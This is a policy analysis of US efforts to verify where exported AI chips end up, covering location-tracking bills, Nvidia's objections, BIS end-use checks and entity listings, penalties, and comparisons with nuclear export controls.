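Nvidia's security chief, David Reber, wrote in August 2025 that the company's chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors" (Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips*). A kill switch would let someone disable a chip remotely, and a backdoor would give someone hidden access to it. An attacker who discovered how to use either one could exploit it too.

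Reber was also responding to the Cyberspace Administration of China, which had just questioned Nvidia about "serious security issues" in its H20 chips. The regulator said American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's chips could be tracked and shut down remotely. Nvidia denied this. It had to reassure Chinese officials that its chips had neither feature while members of Congress were proposing to require tracking.

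Transformer points out that timing a chip's replies doesn't require a back door or a kill switch, and that the bill doesn't require them either. This is true of the initial location requirement, but the 2025 texts also directed Commerce to study ways to "modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips and, within two years of the study, to require any additional mechanisms it found appropriate. Nvidia therefore had reason to worry that Commerce could later require a kill switch.

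The June amendment dropped that part of the study and added that nothing in it directs Commerce to require a kill switch, a location-based lock or physical changes to hardware. That wording does not forbid Commerce from requiring any of these, however. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, described a draft that went further and prohibited features that could disable a chip without due process. If the final text uses the June wording, Nvidia's foreign customers will still have to trust future commerce secretaries not to require such features.

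No wording is likely to satisfy Beijing either. The June requirement applies to chips exported to any foreign country, including H200s that Washington has licensed for sale in China, so Chinese buyers would have to accept American audits or location checks. Commerce could choose a less intrusive mechanism for these sales, but it would then know less about the chips most likely to reach the Chinese military. The immediate commercial loss would be small because Nvidia has stopped selling the H200 to China.

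### Foreign customers and untested technology

According to Transformer, Nvidia's wider concern is that any tracking will make overseas customers distrust its chips. A former congressman makes a similar argument in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026). In 1998 he voted to put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles, and foreign manufacturers responded by marketing satellites without American parts. He fears chip buyers will also turn elsewhere, and notes that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier.

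The satellite case shows that export rules can help foreign competitors, but those rules were much more burdensome than a periodic message from a chip. Huawei's sales are also weak evidence about tracking because they were in China, where the United States already restricts the sale of American chips. They don't show how data centre operators in Japan or Brazil would respond. The former congressman was arguing against three bills together, and the other two would restrict sales directly.

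The Foundation for American Innovation, a policy group that supports the bill, thinks location checks could increase exports by giving officials confidence that chips reach their intended buyers. The texts would let Commerce recommend looser controls for chips with approved mechanisms, but would only require it to consider doing so. A foreign buyer would therefore accept the checks first and might never get easier access.

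The June amendment would also protect sales by letting Commerce waive the requirements if they put an undue burden on American competitiveness and conflicted with national security interests, and if the department's other powers had not dealt with competition from foreign chips. Commerce would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative analysis.

Trade associations also questioned whether the technology was ready. In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association and TechNet, which represents technology companies, asked the House committee for a full review of technical feasibility and standards before it legislated. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, replied that working prototypes already existed on H100s. It called the associations' demand for validation "at a global deployment scale" a catch-22, because they opposed the deployment that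 would provide that validation.

Reuters, citing two people with direct knowledge of Google's operations, reported that the company already tracks AI chips across its own data centres. That supports the claim that tracking can work on a large scale, but Google has no reason to falsify the locations of its own chips. A trial in which independent testers try to defeat the check would be more informative. The June amendment gave the associations part of what they wanted by requiring a study, but it set a deadline for the rule whatever the study found.

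### Checks that may be too weak or too late

The bill's flexibility makes it easier for industry to accept, but could also let ineffective checks satisfy it. Several versions allowed audits, and prosecutors say smugglers prepared replicas for an audit of Super Micro's servers. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund defends audits as a way to include sites that keep their chips offline. That is a good reason to allow audits at those sites, but not at every data centre.

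Much of the alleged smuggling also began with sales inside the United States. The June text would not require a location mechanism on those chips until someone exports them. A smuggler who describes them as generic computer parts would not add one, so the chips could reach China without any location check. This gap would be smaller if chipmakers installed the software on every chip they sold, but the June text does not let Commerce make them do so for chips used in America.

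The 2025 texts gave Commerce one year to study stronger mechanisms and two more to require any it thought appropriate. The June version allows two years for the first study and two years after that, so Commerce might not require any until four years after enactment. It also says Commerce "may" require the improvements, where the original said "shall".

### Decisions left to the regulator

Commerce would have to decide how much error to tolerate. Suppose a million exported chips are all where they should be, and each takes one test a day and passes 99.9 per cent of the time. About 1,000 would fail every day. If companies had to report every failure, the ten extra employees in CBO's estimate would each receive about 100 false alarms a day. If companies had to report a chip only after three failures in a row, and the failures were independent, there would be one false alarm every few years.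 Real failures are often connected, because a network fault can cut off a whole data centre for days, so the rule would also need to cover outages.

The June text would let Commerce require a report whenever a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip has not been diverted, including when the chip never responds. Companies would get "reasonable time" to check or repair the mechanism. But a waiting period long enough for an honest buyer to install new servers would also give a smuggler time to move them. Commerce could require an audit of servers in storage and a signal-delay check once they are running.

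Commerce would also have to decide who sees the data. The bill would let it keep a record of each exported chip's location and current end user, which would be valuable to investigators but also to spies and competitors. Under the June text, Commerce would have to consider how companies should share information securely and how the rule would work in countries that restrict sending data abroad. The text does not require Commerce to share the record with host governments, so Malaysia's trade minister might still not get his list of importers.

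The requirement applies when somebody exports, re-exports or transfers a chip, so it wouldn't cover most chips already abroad at first. An older chip could come under the rule when its owner sells it, even within the same country, and the seller would then need a mechanism that works on that model. Fleet Intelligence can't yet attest the H100 and H200, so Commerce might have to rely on audits for those chips.

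## Responding to a failed check

A failed check rarely proves that anyone diverted the goods. The servers may be at another of the buyer's sites, the company may have moved, or its government may have kept the inspector out. Sellers and officials generally need stronger evidence for more severe responses.

| Response | Who decides | Evidence needed | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the shipment | Seller or customs | An unresolved red flag | Delays one sale |
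| Refuse the licence | Licensing office | An unacceptable risk of diversion | Stops one sale |
| Put the party on the Unverified List | BIS | A check that BIS could not complete satisfactorily | Adds conditions to every sale to that party |
| Put the party on the Entity List | A committee of US departments | Specific facts that point to a significant risk | Requires a licence, usually refused |
| Fine the seller | BIS, usually in a settlement | A violation, which need not be deliberate | Costs the seller money |
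| Prosecute | Prosecutors and a court | Proof of a deliberate violation | Prison, fines or forfeiture |
| Intercept the goods | The country where the goods are | Timely information about a particular consignment | Stops those goods |

The seller can usually act first because it needs no proof to turn down an order. In October 2023, one defendant in the Thai case allegedly ordered 750 servers for $170 million, including 600 with chips that needed a licence for China, but one company's compliance controls stopped the purchase (Gerut, 2026, *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled*). Since a buyer can try again elsewhere, as this group allegedly did, governments publish lists that warn every seller at once.

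BIS's Unverified List is milder than its Entity List. According to the Federal Register's *Revisions to the Unverified List* (2022), BIS may add a company if it cannot find the company, if the host government won't schedule a visit, or if the company can't produce the goods or account for them. At that point BIS may know too little for an Entity List entry. Exporters can still supply a company on the Unverified List, but they can't use licence exceptions. If the goods need no licence, exporters must first obtain a written statement from the company, which is weak protection against a firm that has already lied on an end-user certificate.

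To add a party to the Entity List, the government needs "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts", that the party has acted or may act against American security or foreign policy interests (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Commerce Adds 36 to Entity List*, 2022). The committee that decides includes the departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, and sometimes the Treasury. It adds a party by majority vote but removes one only by unanimous vote.

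Politics can also affect the timing. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, but BIS did not list the company until 17 months later. Before then, BIS had added nobody to the list since October 2025, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). The government had also held off adding the Chinese AI company DeepSeek and the memory-chip maker CXMT.

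Interception stops the goods themselves, but officials have to know which consignment to open and have legal power over it. American officers could disrupt two of the alleged Janford shipments under American law, and the government is now seeking forfeiture of 50 H200 chips. They would need Malaysia's help to stop a shipment in Kuala Lumpur. A seizure can also miss part of a ship's cargo, as happened with the BBC China if Tahir was right that another consignment on board reached Libya.

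Officials also have to follow up on the checks they have made. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026), which concerns Russia and Belarus, found weaknesses in how BIS recorded results and completed enforcement actions. BIS accepted four of its six recommendations.

### The 60-day clock of October 2022

BIS can't make a foreign government admit its inspectors, so in October 2022 it began threatening the companies its inspectors could not visit. Kevin Kurland, a BIS official, said China had not allowed a check in more than two years, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Has Completed Over 130 China End-Use Checks Since UVL Policy Change* (2024).

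Under the new policy, BIS asks the host government to arrange a check. If the government's inaction prevents the check for 60 days, BIS can put the company on the Unverified List. After another 60 days without a check, BIS starts the process of moving the company to the Entity List. BIS also amended its regulations so that a host government's sustained lack of cooperation can justify an Entity List entry, even if the company has done nothing wrong.

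On 7 October, the day the policy began, BIS added 31 Chinese parties to the Unverified List, including universities and the memory-chip maker Yangtze Memory Technologies. For parties already on the list, the second 60-day period started that day, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Announces Significant Changes to How It Administers Unverified and Entity Lists*. That period would have ended on 6 December.

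Chinese companies soon began asking American officials for checks, Che reported in the South China Morning Post. By mid-December BIS had removed a net 25 Chinese parties from its restricted lists after successful checks. It removed another 27 the following August, according to its *Commerce to Remove 33 Parties from the Unverified List* (2023). BIS completed more than 130 checks in China in the policy's first year. It added Yangtze Memory to the Entity List in December 2022, but said the listing was unrelated to a blocked check.

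Russia did not respond the same way, and BIS moved nine Russian parties to the Entity List. The threat probably worked better on China because Chinese companies still had a large trade in American goods to protect and could press their government to cooperate. Russian companies had already lost much of that trade after the invasion of Ukraine.

The policy is hard on an honest company whose government blocks the visit, but BIS can't establish that the company is honest without a visit. China's cooperation also may not last. Alan Estevez, then the head of BIS, said in December 2022 that it was "not the first time we've seen such a change of attitude" (Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Seeing 'Better' End-Use Checks in China* (2022)). A year later, BIS added 13 more Chinese companies to its Unverified List because it had been unable to verify them (Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Adds 13 Chinese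 Companies to Unverified List* (2023)).

### Renamed firms and the 50 per cent rule

A listed company can register a subsidiary under another name, or its owners can start a new firm. A seller who searches the restricted-party lists for the new name will find nothing. Until September 2025, American export rules generally did not extend a company's Entity List restrictions to its unlisted, legally distinct subsidiaries.

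The Affiliates Rule, which took effect on 29 September 2025, extends the restrictions on listed parties to any foreign company in which they own at least 50 per cent. It also applies to owners that are on a military end-user list or under certain sanctions. BIS published the rule in the Federal Register as *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025).

The rule adds stakes together. If one party on the Entity List owns 30 per cent of a firm and another owns 20 per cent, the firm is covered, as National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* explains. The rule also applies down a chain of companies. If a listed company owns 60 per cent of a holding company that owns half of a trading firm, the rule covers the holding company and therefore the trading firm, although the listed company's indirect stake in the trading firm is only 30 per cent.

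Exporters would have to check who owns a buyer as well as the buyer's name. If an exporter knows that a listed party owns part of a foreign buyer but not how much, it must find out the size of the stake or apply for a licence, according to Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* (2026).

There are still several ways around the rule. A listed party can keep 49 per cent of a firm and control it through the board. The rule also excludes American companies, so it would not cover a front company in Florida, whoever owned it. Nor does it automatically cover a new firm set up by a listed company's owners if they are not listed themselves. BIS has listed both Megaspeed and its parent Swiftdata, so the rule would cover any foreign company in which either owns at least half. But C4ADS could not establish who owns Swiftdata, and the rule might not cover another company registered by that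 owner.

None of this currently applies, because BIS suspended the rule for a year from 10 November 2025 under a trade truce in which China suspended restrictions on rare-earth exports. The two governments later extended the truce, and on 9 November 2026 BIS extended the suspension through 10 January 2027, according to Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026). The rule will return after that date unless BIS acts again. Using the rule in trade negotiations makes it less reliable for enforcement, because exporters can't tell whether the checks they are preparing will be required in a few weeks.

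### Penalties and gains

Courts in three countries convicted members of the Khan network, but the punishments were mostly modest. A German court sentenced the engineer Gotthard Lerch to five and a half years in 2008. In South Africa, Gerhard Wisser, a German businessman involved with the factory outside Johannesburg, pleaded guilty in 2007 and received an 18-year suspended sentence. A Swiss court sentenced Urs Tinner to 50 months and his brother Marco to 41 months in 2012, which they had already served before the trial. Malaysia held Tahir for about four years without trying him.

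Governments may have granted some of this leniency in exchange for information. Wisser made a plea agreement, and Urs Tinner has said that he worked with the CIA. A government that learns about a network from one of its members may have good reason not to seek the longest sentence, but others considering the same illicit trade see only that the sentence was short.

The gauge cases ended in longer prison terms, though the goods were worth much less. Cheng received nine years for sending Iran 1,185 gauges worth about $2 million. The Chinese national sentenced in Los Angeles in June 2026 received a year and a day for a conspiracy to export AI chips worth tens of millions of dollars. The end use probably mattered more than the value, since the judge found that Cheng had supported the development of a nuclear weapon. One chip sentence is too few to establish a pattern, and the largest cases have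 not yet reached sentencing.

Profits in the chip trade can be large. In the Thai case, one defendant allegedly wrote that each order could bring millions in profit. Another replied that "no one can hold it as evidence against us", according to court records that Gerut quotes. If the message is genuine, he did not expect to be punished at all, so the length of a possible sentence did not affect his decision.

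Companies have paid much more than individuals. Gerut counts nearly $420 million in penalties and forfeitures over the 12 months to May 2026. Most of this came from Applied Materials and the chip-design software company Cadence, and neither case concerned AI chips. Applied Materials' $252 million penalty was twice the value of the equipment it had shipped. That is a strong response to a congressional subcommittee's earlier complaint that BIS had not imposed fines large enough "to compel better compliance".

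Even a fine of this size deters a company only if it thinks it might be caught. Suppose a company expects a 20 per cent profit on an illegal sale and a fine of twice the sale's value if BIS finds out. If the chance of being caught is below 10 per cent, the expected fine is smaller than the profit and the sale makes money on average, leaving aside the damage to the company's reputation and the risk of prison for its managers.

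Nobody knows how likely a smuggler is to be caught. The Bureau of Industry and Security says it had about 150 agents and 40 analysts when the United States exported more than 32 million dual-use items a year, or roughly 168,000 for each of them. Most of those exports were harmless, and tips and intelligence direct investigators to the others, so a smuggler is more likely to be caught than this ratio suggests. The administration has asked for 1,077 positions at the bureau for fiscal year 2027, which Gerut says would double its workforce. On this evidence, raising the chance of detection looks more promising than raising penalties. But the cases are not conclusive, because they leave out both the people whom the penalties deterred and those who got away.

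### Enforcement in other countries

Once goods are abroad, the response depends on what local law prohibits. Malaysia could not charge SCOPE over the centrifuge parts because its police found no offence. When Germany refused a licence for IBM's computer, IBM's Moscow subsidiary had other machines sent from the Netherlands.

Taiwan has taken the strongest action in the chip cases. It requires its own export licence for the B300 servers, so its customs officers could stop the last 56 and its prosecutors could bring charges without relying on American law. Malaysia's permit rule also gives officials grounds to stop a re-export, but it does not cover chips that stay in the country.

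Singapore's approach is narrower. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong's position is that Singapore does not enforce American controls but will not be used to evade them. Officials can therefore punish a false declaration, but it is hard for them to act on a truthfully declared export that broke only American rules. The Korea Times reports that officials could not charge Alice Huang but barred her from returning. An entry ban requires less proof than a prosecution, but it doesn't recover any chips.

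Wong's position is reasonable for a country that trades heavily with both powers. Adopting every American restriction would also mean accepting changes that Washington makes for its own diplomatic reasons. But the position leaves a gap when the buyer is in Singapore and the goods are elsewhere, as with Megaspeed.

### Rewards for whistleblowers

The people best placed to detect smuggling often work for the companies involved. Employees at MKS's Shanghai office knew that the customers named on its purchase orders were false. If the allegations in the Super Micro case are true, many people must have seen or handled the thousands of replica servers.

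In May 2026 the US Senate unanimously passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would pay whistleblowers. *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026), from Sen. Mark Warner's office, sets out the terms. Someone whose original information leads to a fine could receive 10 to 30 per cent of the money collected. For a fine as large as Applied Materials', that would be $25 million to $76 million. BIS would have to open a formal investigation within 60 days of a credible report and update the whistleblower every 30 days. The awards would come from a fund financed by export-control fines.

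The reward would be most attractive to employees of large companies, which can pay large fines. It offers less to somebody who works for a front company with no money, since a prison sentence alone produces nothing to share. The bill also promises confidentiality and protection from retaliation, but American law may do little for an employee in Shanghai or Bangkok who loses a job. BIS would also need staff to investigate more reports, including those from people hoping for a payment.

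The bill still needs House approval, and there is no sign of a House vote since May. *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (The Korea Times, 2026) lists three chip bills in the Senate's defence bill, and this one is not among them. If the bill does not pass before the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

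## How checking AI chips differs from checking nuclear goods

Experience with centrifuge parts and pressure gauges is a guide to AI chips only if the two trades are alike in the ways that matter. The argument for relying on it has three premises:

1. Both kinds of goods are dual-use.
2. Few companies make them.
3. Barred users get them through intermediaries.

The argument that checks that worked on nuclear goods should also work on chips assumes that the nuclear checks did work. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues (2024) give nuclear controls some of the credit for the slow spread of nuclear weapons to new states and for the absence of nuclear terrorism. That is reasonable, but Pakistan and North Korea built weapons despite the controls. Alliances and cost probably kept other countries from trying, so nobody can say how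 much export checks contributed.

### Uranium, centrifuges and gauges

Supporters of the analogy usually compare chips with uranium. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) want governments to treat advanced chips "like we treat enriched uranium", by knowing where they are and keeping them from rogue actors. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, went further in January 2026 when he compared allowing chip sales to China with "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", according to Semafor's *Anthropic* (2026).

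Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects both versions of the analogy. In the interview *Jensen Huang*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel compared computing power with enriched uranium. Huang called this "a lousy analogy" and said that China can make chips itself. In Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang says comparing GPUs to atomic bombs is stupid*, he points out that a billion people have Nvidia processors. This is a good answer to Amodei, since a bomb has no civil use, but a weaker one to Hendrycks and colleagues, because most of those people presumably have a graphics card at home rather than an eight-chip server.

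A centrifuge may be a better nuclear comparison for an AI chip than uranium. Sastry and colleagues note that a chip does the processing, while uranium is the material being processed, so they compare a chip to a centrifuge and a data centre to an enrichment plant. They also warn that chips are harder to detect at a port than nuclear material because they are not radioactive. But gauges, maraging steel and unused centrifuge parts aren't radioactive either, and a radiation detector would not have picked out the aluminium parts on the BBC China. Chips are therefore no harder to find than the dual-use goods that export officials have always had to check.

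*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of such work object that AI is a general-purpose technology, that software is hard to detect, that private companies lead its development and that people disagree about its risks. Hatz replies that the comparison can be useful even where the two fields differ, because it provides concepts such as deterrence, offers cautionary examples of failed policies and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. This is a good defence of studying nuclear history, but it doesn't justify the argument above because, as Hatz accepts, transferring a policy directly requires a much closer similarity.

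In one of the more optimistic works in her review, Mauricio Baker argues that the problems of verifying AI agreements could become about as manageable as those of nuclear arms control if governments concentrate on hardware and prepare the methods in advance.

### Testing the three premises

The first premise is true, but illicit purchases of chips are harder to tell from lawful ones than illicit purchases of most nuclear goods, because almost any large business might want AI servers. The lawful trade is also very large. Chen reports in *Forget tariffs. New US chip rules are the bigger concern* that Nvidia booked $10.2 billion of revenue in Singapore in the quarter ending in July 2025, or 22 per cent of its worldwide total, which implies a total of about $46 billion. The $2.5 billion of servers in the Super Micro case, bought over two years, equals about 5 per cent of that quarter's revenue.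 It is also more than a thousand times the value of the gauges that Sihai Cheng sent to Iran.

Sales records don't show where the chips are. According to The Straits Times' *S'pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*, companies in Singapore use only about 1 per cent of Nvidia's chips. Most of the chips sold through Singapore go to another country without entering Singapore, so a Singapore invoice for chips that are now in Japan would not be unusual.

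Chips have an advantage over nuclear goods because their production depends on fewer companies. Sastry and colleagues cite a count of between 6 and 59 manufacturers for each dual-use item on the NSG's list, while a single company carries out some steps in making advanced chips. A buyer refused by one gauge maker could try several others. A chip designer can also put a secret key in every unit, while 59 gauge makers are unlikely to all do the same. But this helps mainly at the factory. After that, chips pass through server makers, distributors and cloud companies, of which there are many.

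AI chips may not always come from so few makers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of proposed controls, estimates that governments could lose their leverage over manufacturing by about 2032 on pessimistic assumptions, or 2036 on optimistic ones. It also expects new on-chip mechanisms to take six to eight years or more to develop and install widely. Mechanisms begun in 2026 would be ready between 2032 and 2034 at the earliest, which may be too late. These dates are one author's rough estimates, but they are a reason to prefer methods that work on existing chips.

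Cheng made the gauges hard to trace by removing their serial numbers, but an H100 can already identify itself without a label. Nvidia designed this feature for cloud customers, and it does not protect the chip from physical attack. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that protection need not be perfect, since even a state laboratory that could break into one chip would find it uneconomic to break into thousands. A flaw planted at the factory would be more serious because it could affect all of them.

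Chips also lose their value faster. If Tahir's account is true, Iran paid $3 million in the mid-1990s for centrifuges that Pakistan had already used. A B300 has about 3.4 times the processing performance of an H100, a chip only a few years older. Old chips do remain useful, and smugglers allegedly still wanted A100s in late 2024, four years after Nvidia introduced them. But a missing chip is worth much less if inspectors find it after five years than after five months, so slow checks are a bigger problem for chips than for centrifuges.

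The cases support the third premise best. CNAS (2023), the Center for a New American Security in Washington, predicted that chip smuggling would become larger and more organised, drawing "a direct analogy" with the smuggling of dual-use goods to Iran and North Korea. Later cases fit its prediction about scale, although prosecutors mostly describe traders and companies rather than a state buying programme.

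A barred user can also get computing power without smuggling chips, by renting it from data centres abroad. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, forecast that by the end of 2027 China would get nearly a third of its advanced computing power this way and another 7 per cent from smuggled chips. The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026) notes that the forecast predates the November rule. When a country pays a foreign plant to enrich uranium, inspectors can weigh the cargo that comes back, but a model trained on rented chips comes back as a file.

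### What partial leakage means

A nuclear weapons programme needs many things, and the lack of one can delay the rest. Iraq had flow-forming machines and maraging steel, but its engineers could not make a working steel rotor from them. An AI server, by contrast, arrives as a complete machine. Each server that gets past the checks adds to its owner's computing power, even if officials stop the rest of the order.

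A calculation gives an idea of the quantities. The European Union presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. An H100 performs up to 15,832 ÷ 16 ≈ 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Assuming that it achieves 40 per cent of this in practice, the training takes

10^25 ÷ (0.4 × 990 × 10^12) ≈ 2.5 × 10^10 chip-seconds

or about 292,000 days' work for one chip. A developer with 2,900 H100s would need roughly 100 days. If export controls stopped nine out of ten of those chips, the remaining 290 would need about 1,000 days, by which time the model would probably be out of date. The developer could instead train a model with a tenth of the computing power in the original 100 days. To train one with ten times the computing power in that time, it would need about 29,000 chips.

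Working centrifuges add up in much the same way. If 1,500 centrifuges of Iraq's early design could enrich enough uranium for one weapon in a year, 750 could do so in two. But a country can't build a bomb with half the uranium it needs, while a company can still train and run models with half the chips it wanted.

Stopping most purchases therefore achieves most of a chip control's purpose, but a nuclear control that does so may still fail if the programme gets its missing part from the one sale that officials overlook. The 56 servers that Taiwanese customs officers stopped would have held 448 B300s, if each had eight, with as much computing power as about 1,500 H100s. Stopping them was worthwhile even though 74 others had allegedly reached China. An inspector of AI servers can also concentrate on large diversions, which are much easier to find than small ones.

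Patel and Huang disagree about whether partial controls are worth having. Huang says China already has more than enough computing power to create the dangers Patel fears. He says it has plenty of electricity, so it can make up for slower chips by using more of them. He thinks the controls could have the effect Patel wants only if China had no computing power at all.

Patel replies that there is no single threshold, because more computing power always allows a better model or more copies of it. A million copies of an AI hacker would be more dangerous than a thousand. A lead of even a few months would also give American companies time to fix flaws in their software before a Chinese model could find them. He also questions how Huang can say both that Nvidia's chips are much better and that China would manage just as well without them. Huang answers that buyers take what they can get when they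 have no better choice.

Patel has the stronger argument. Chinese buyers would have little reason to pay for smuggled Nvidia chips if slower ones served them equally well, and Huang's company gains from selling to them. But Huang is right that China has other sources. If the Institute for Progress is right, ending all smuggling would remove only 7 per cent of China's advanced computing power, and ending foreign rental as well would still leave about three-fifths. Other estimates of the smuggled share are much higher. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) predicts that export controls alone will largely fail to slow Chinese AI, partly for reasons other than smuggling.

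In one respect, chips may have a threshold after all. Anyone who obtains a trained model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, can copy them and run the model with far less computing power than training took. A leak of enough chips for one successful training run could therefore have effects well beyond those chips. Sastry and colleagues see no obvious nuclear parallel, since having a weapon's design is often not enough to build the weapon.

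Chips in different places may also be able to train a model together. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) using computers on different continents, linked by ordinary internet connections. Nobody knows whether this method can work for the largest models. If it can, a smuggler won't need to gather thousands of chips in one building, where a large electricity supply might attract attention. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* therefore recommends tracking chips rather than data centres, of which about 500 already have more than 10 megawatts of capacity.

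### A treaty norm and one country's policy

Nearly every state has joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and UN Security Council Resolution 1540 requires all states to have export controls. A treaty member without nuclear weapons breaks its own promise if it secretly enriches uranium for a bomb. An official in a transit country who stops centrifuge parts is carrying out his own government's obligations, even if another country supplied the warning.

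China has not promised to do without American chips. After the November 2026 rule, its Commerce Ministry expressed "strong dissatisfaction and firm opposition" and threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. A Foreign Ministry spokesman called the rule "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", the Chinese state newspaper Global Times reported in *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips*. Given this opposition, American officials can't expect the Chinese government to help them find diverted chips.

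Checks on AI chips also depend on transit countries such as Singapore, which is willing to help with American checks but does not enforce American controls. Those controls apply to a Singapore company that resells chips to a neighbouring country, even if the chips never pass through the United States, according to The Business Times' *The opportunity for Singapore in tighter export controls*. Chen argues that Washington is increasingly willing to act alone on chips, even when this hurts its partners. Acting alone may make companies that need Nvidia's products comply quickly, but it gives their governments little reason to look for violations themselves.

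Changes in American policy make it harder for Washington to ask transit countries for help, because those countries may reasonably wonder whether a shipment they stop today will be lawful next year. Washington prosecuted people for smuggling H200s while preparing to license the same model for China. The Business Times also describes a tacit bargain in which the United States held back new technology restrictions in return for Chinese minerals.

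Nuclear controls also met resistance at first. In the 1970s, according to Stewart, France resisted a formal suppliers' group and thought it discriminatory to tie exports to the treaty. Members worried about looking like a cartel and kept their work secret until press leaks encouraged them to publish it. Developing countries were the group's customers but did not belong to it. Hatz notes that proposals to control AI through a "club" of advanced states face the same criticism of inequality as the nuclear system.

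French officials particularly wanted to avoid a nuclear version of CoCom, the committee through which Western countries restricted technology sales to the Soviet bloc. Lind and Mastanduno (2025), in *Hard Then, Harder Now*, draw lessons from CoCom for today's controls on China. CoCom's list grew over time, which weakened enforcement and encouraged suppliers to defect. The Soviet Union still obtained key technologies through smuggling, espionage and third countries, and *Hard Then, Harder Now* does not attribute the Soviet Union's technological decline to a lack of access. In terms of legitimacy, CoCom resembles AI chip controls more than the nuclear system does, because it also restricted a rival without the rival's consent. But CoCom had no equivalent of a chip that can identify itself, so its record may make the technical side of enforcing chip controls look harder than it is.

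In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2025) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement", a treaty that would do for advanced chips what the Non-Proliferation Treaty does for nuclear weapons. Until then, he would keep strengthening existing controls so that governments have something to build on. Persuading China to join would be difficult. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of nuclear technology under the Baruch Plan, and the Soviet Union refused. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, conclude that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. They think the later treaty became possible only when both superpowers were vulnerable and wanted to stop nuclear weapons from spreading further. They doubt that the major powers have reached a similar understanding about AI.

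China accepts export controls in principle. In 2026 it proposed to restrict or ban exports of 40 technologies, including 23 in AI and several in chip design, partly for national security reasons, according to an AP report carried by Boston 25 News, *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*. The US and China might therefore be able to agree on a common rule for buyers they both distrust. Such a rule would not help with the diversions that worry American officials most, because those chips go to China.
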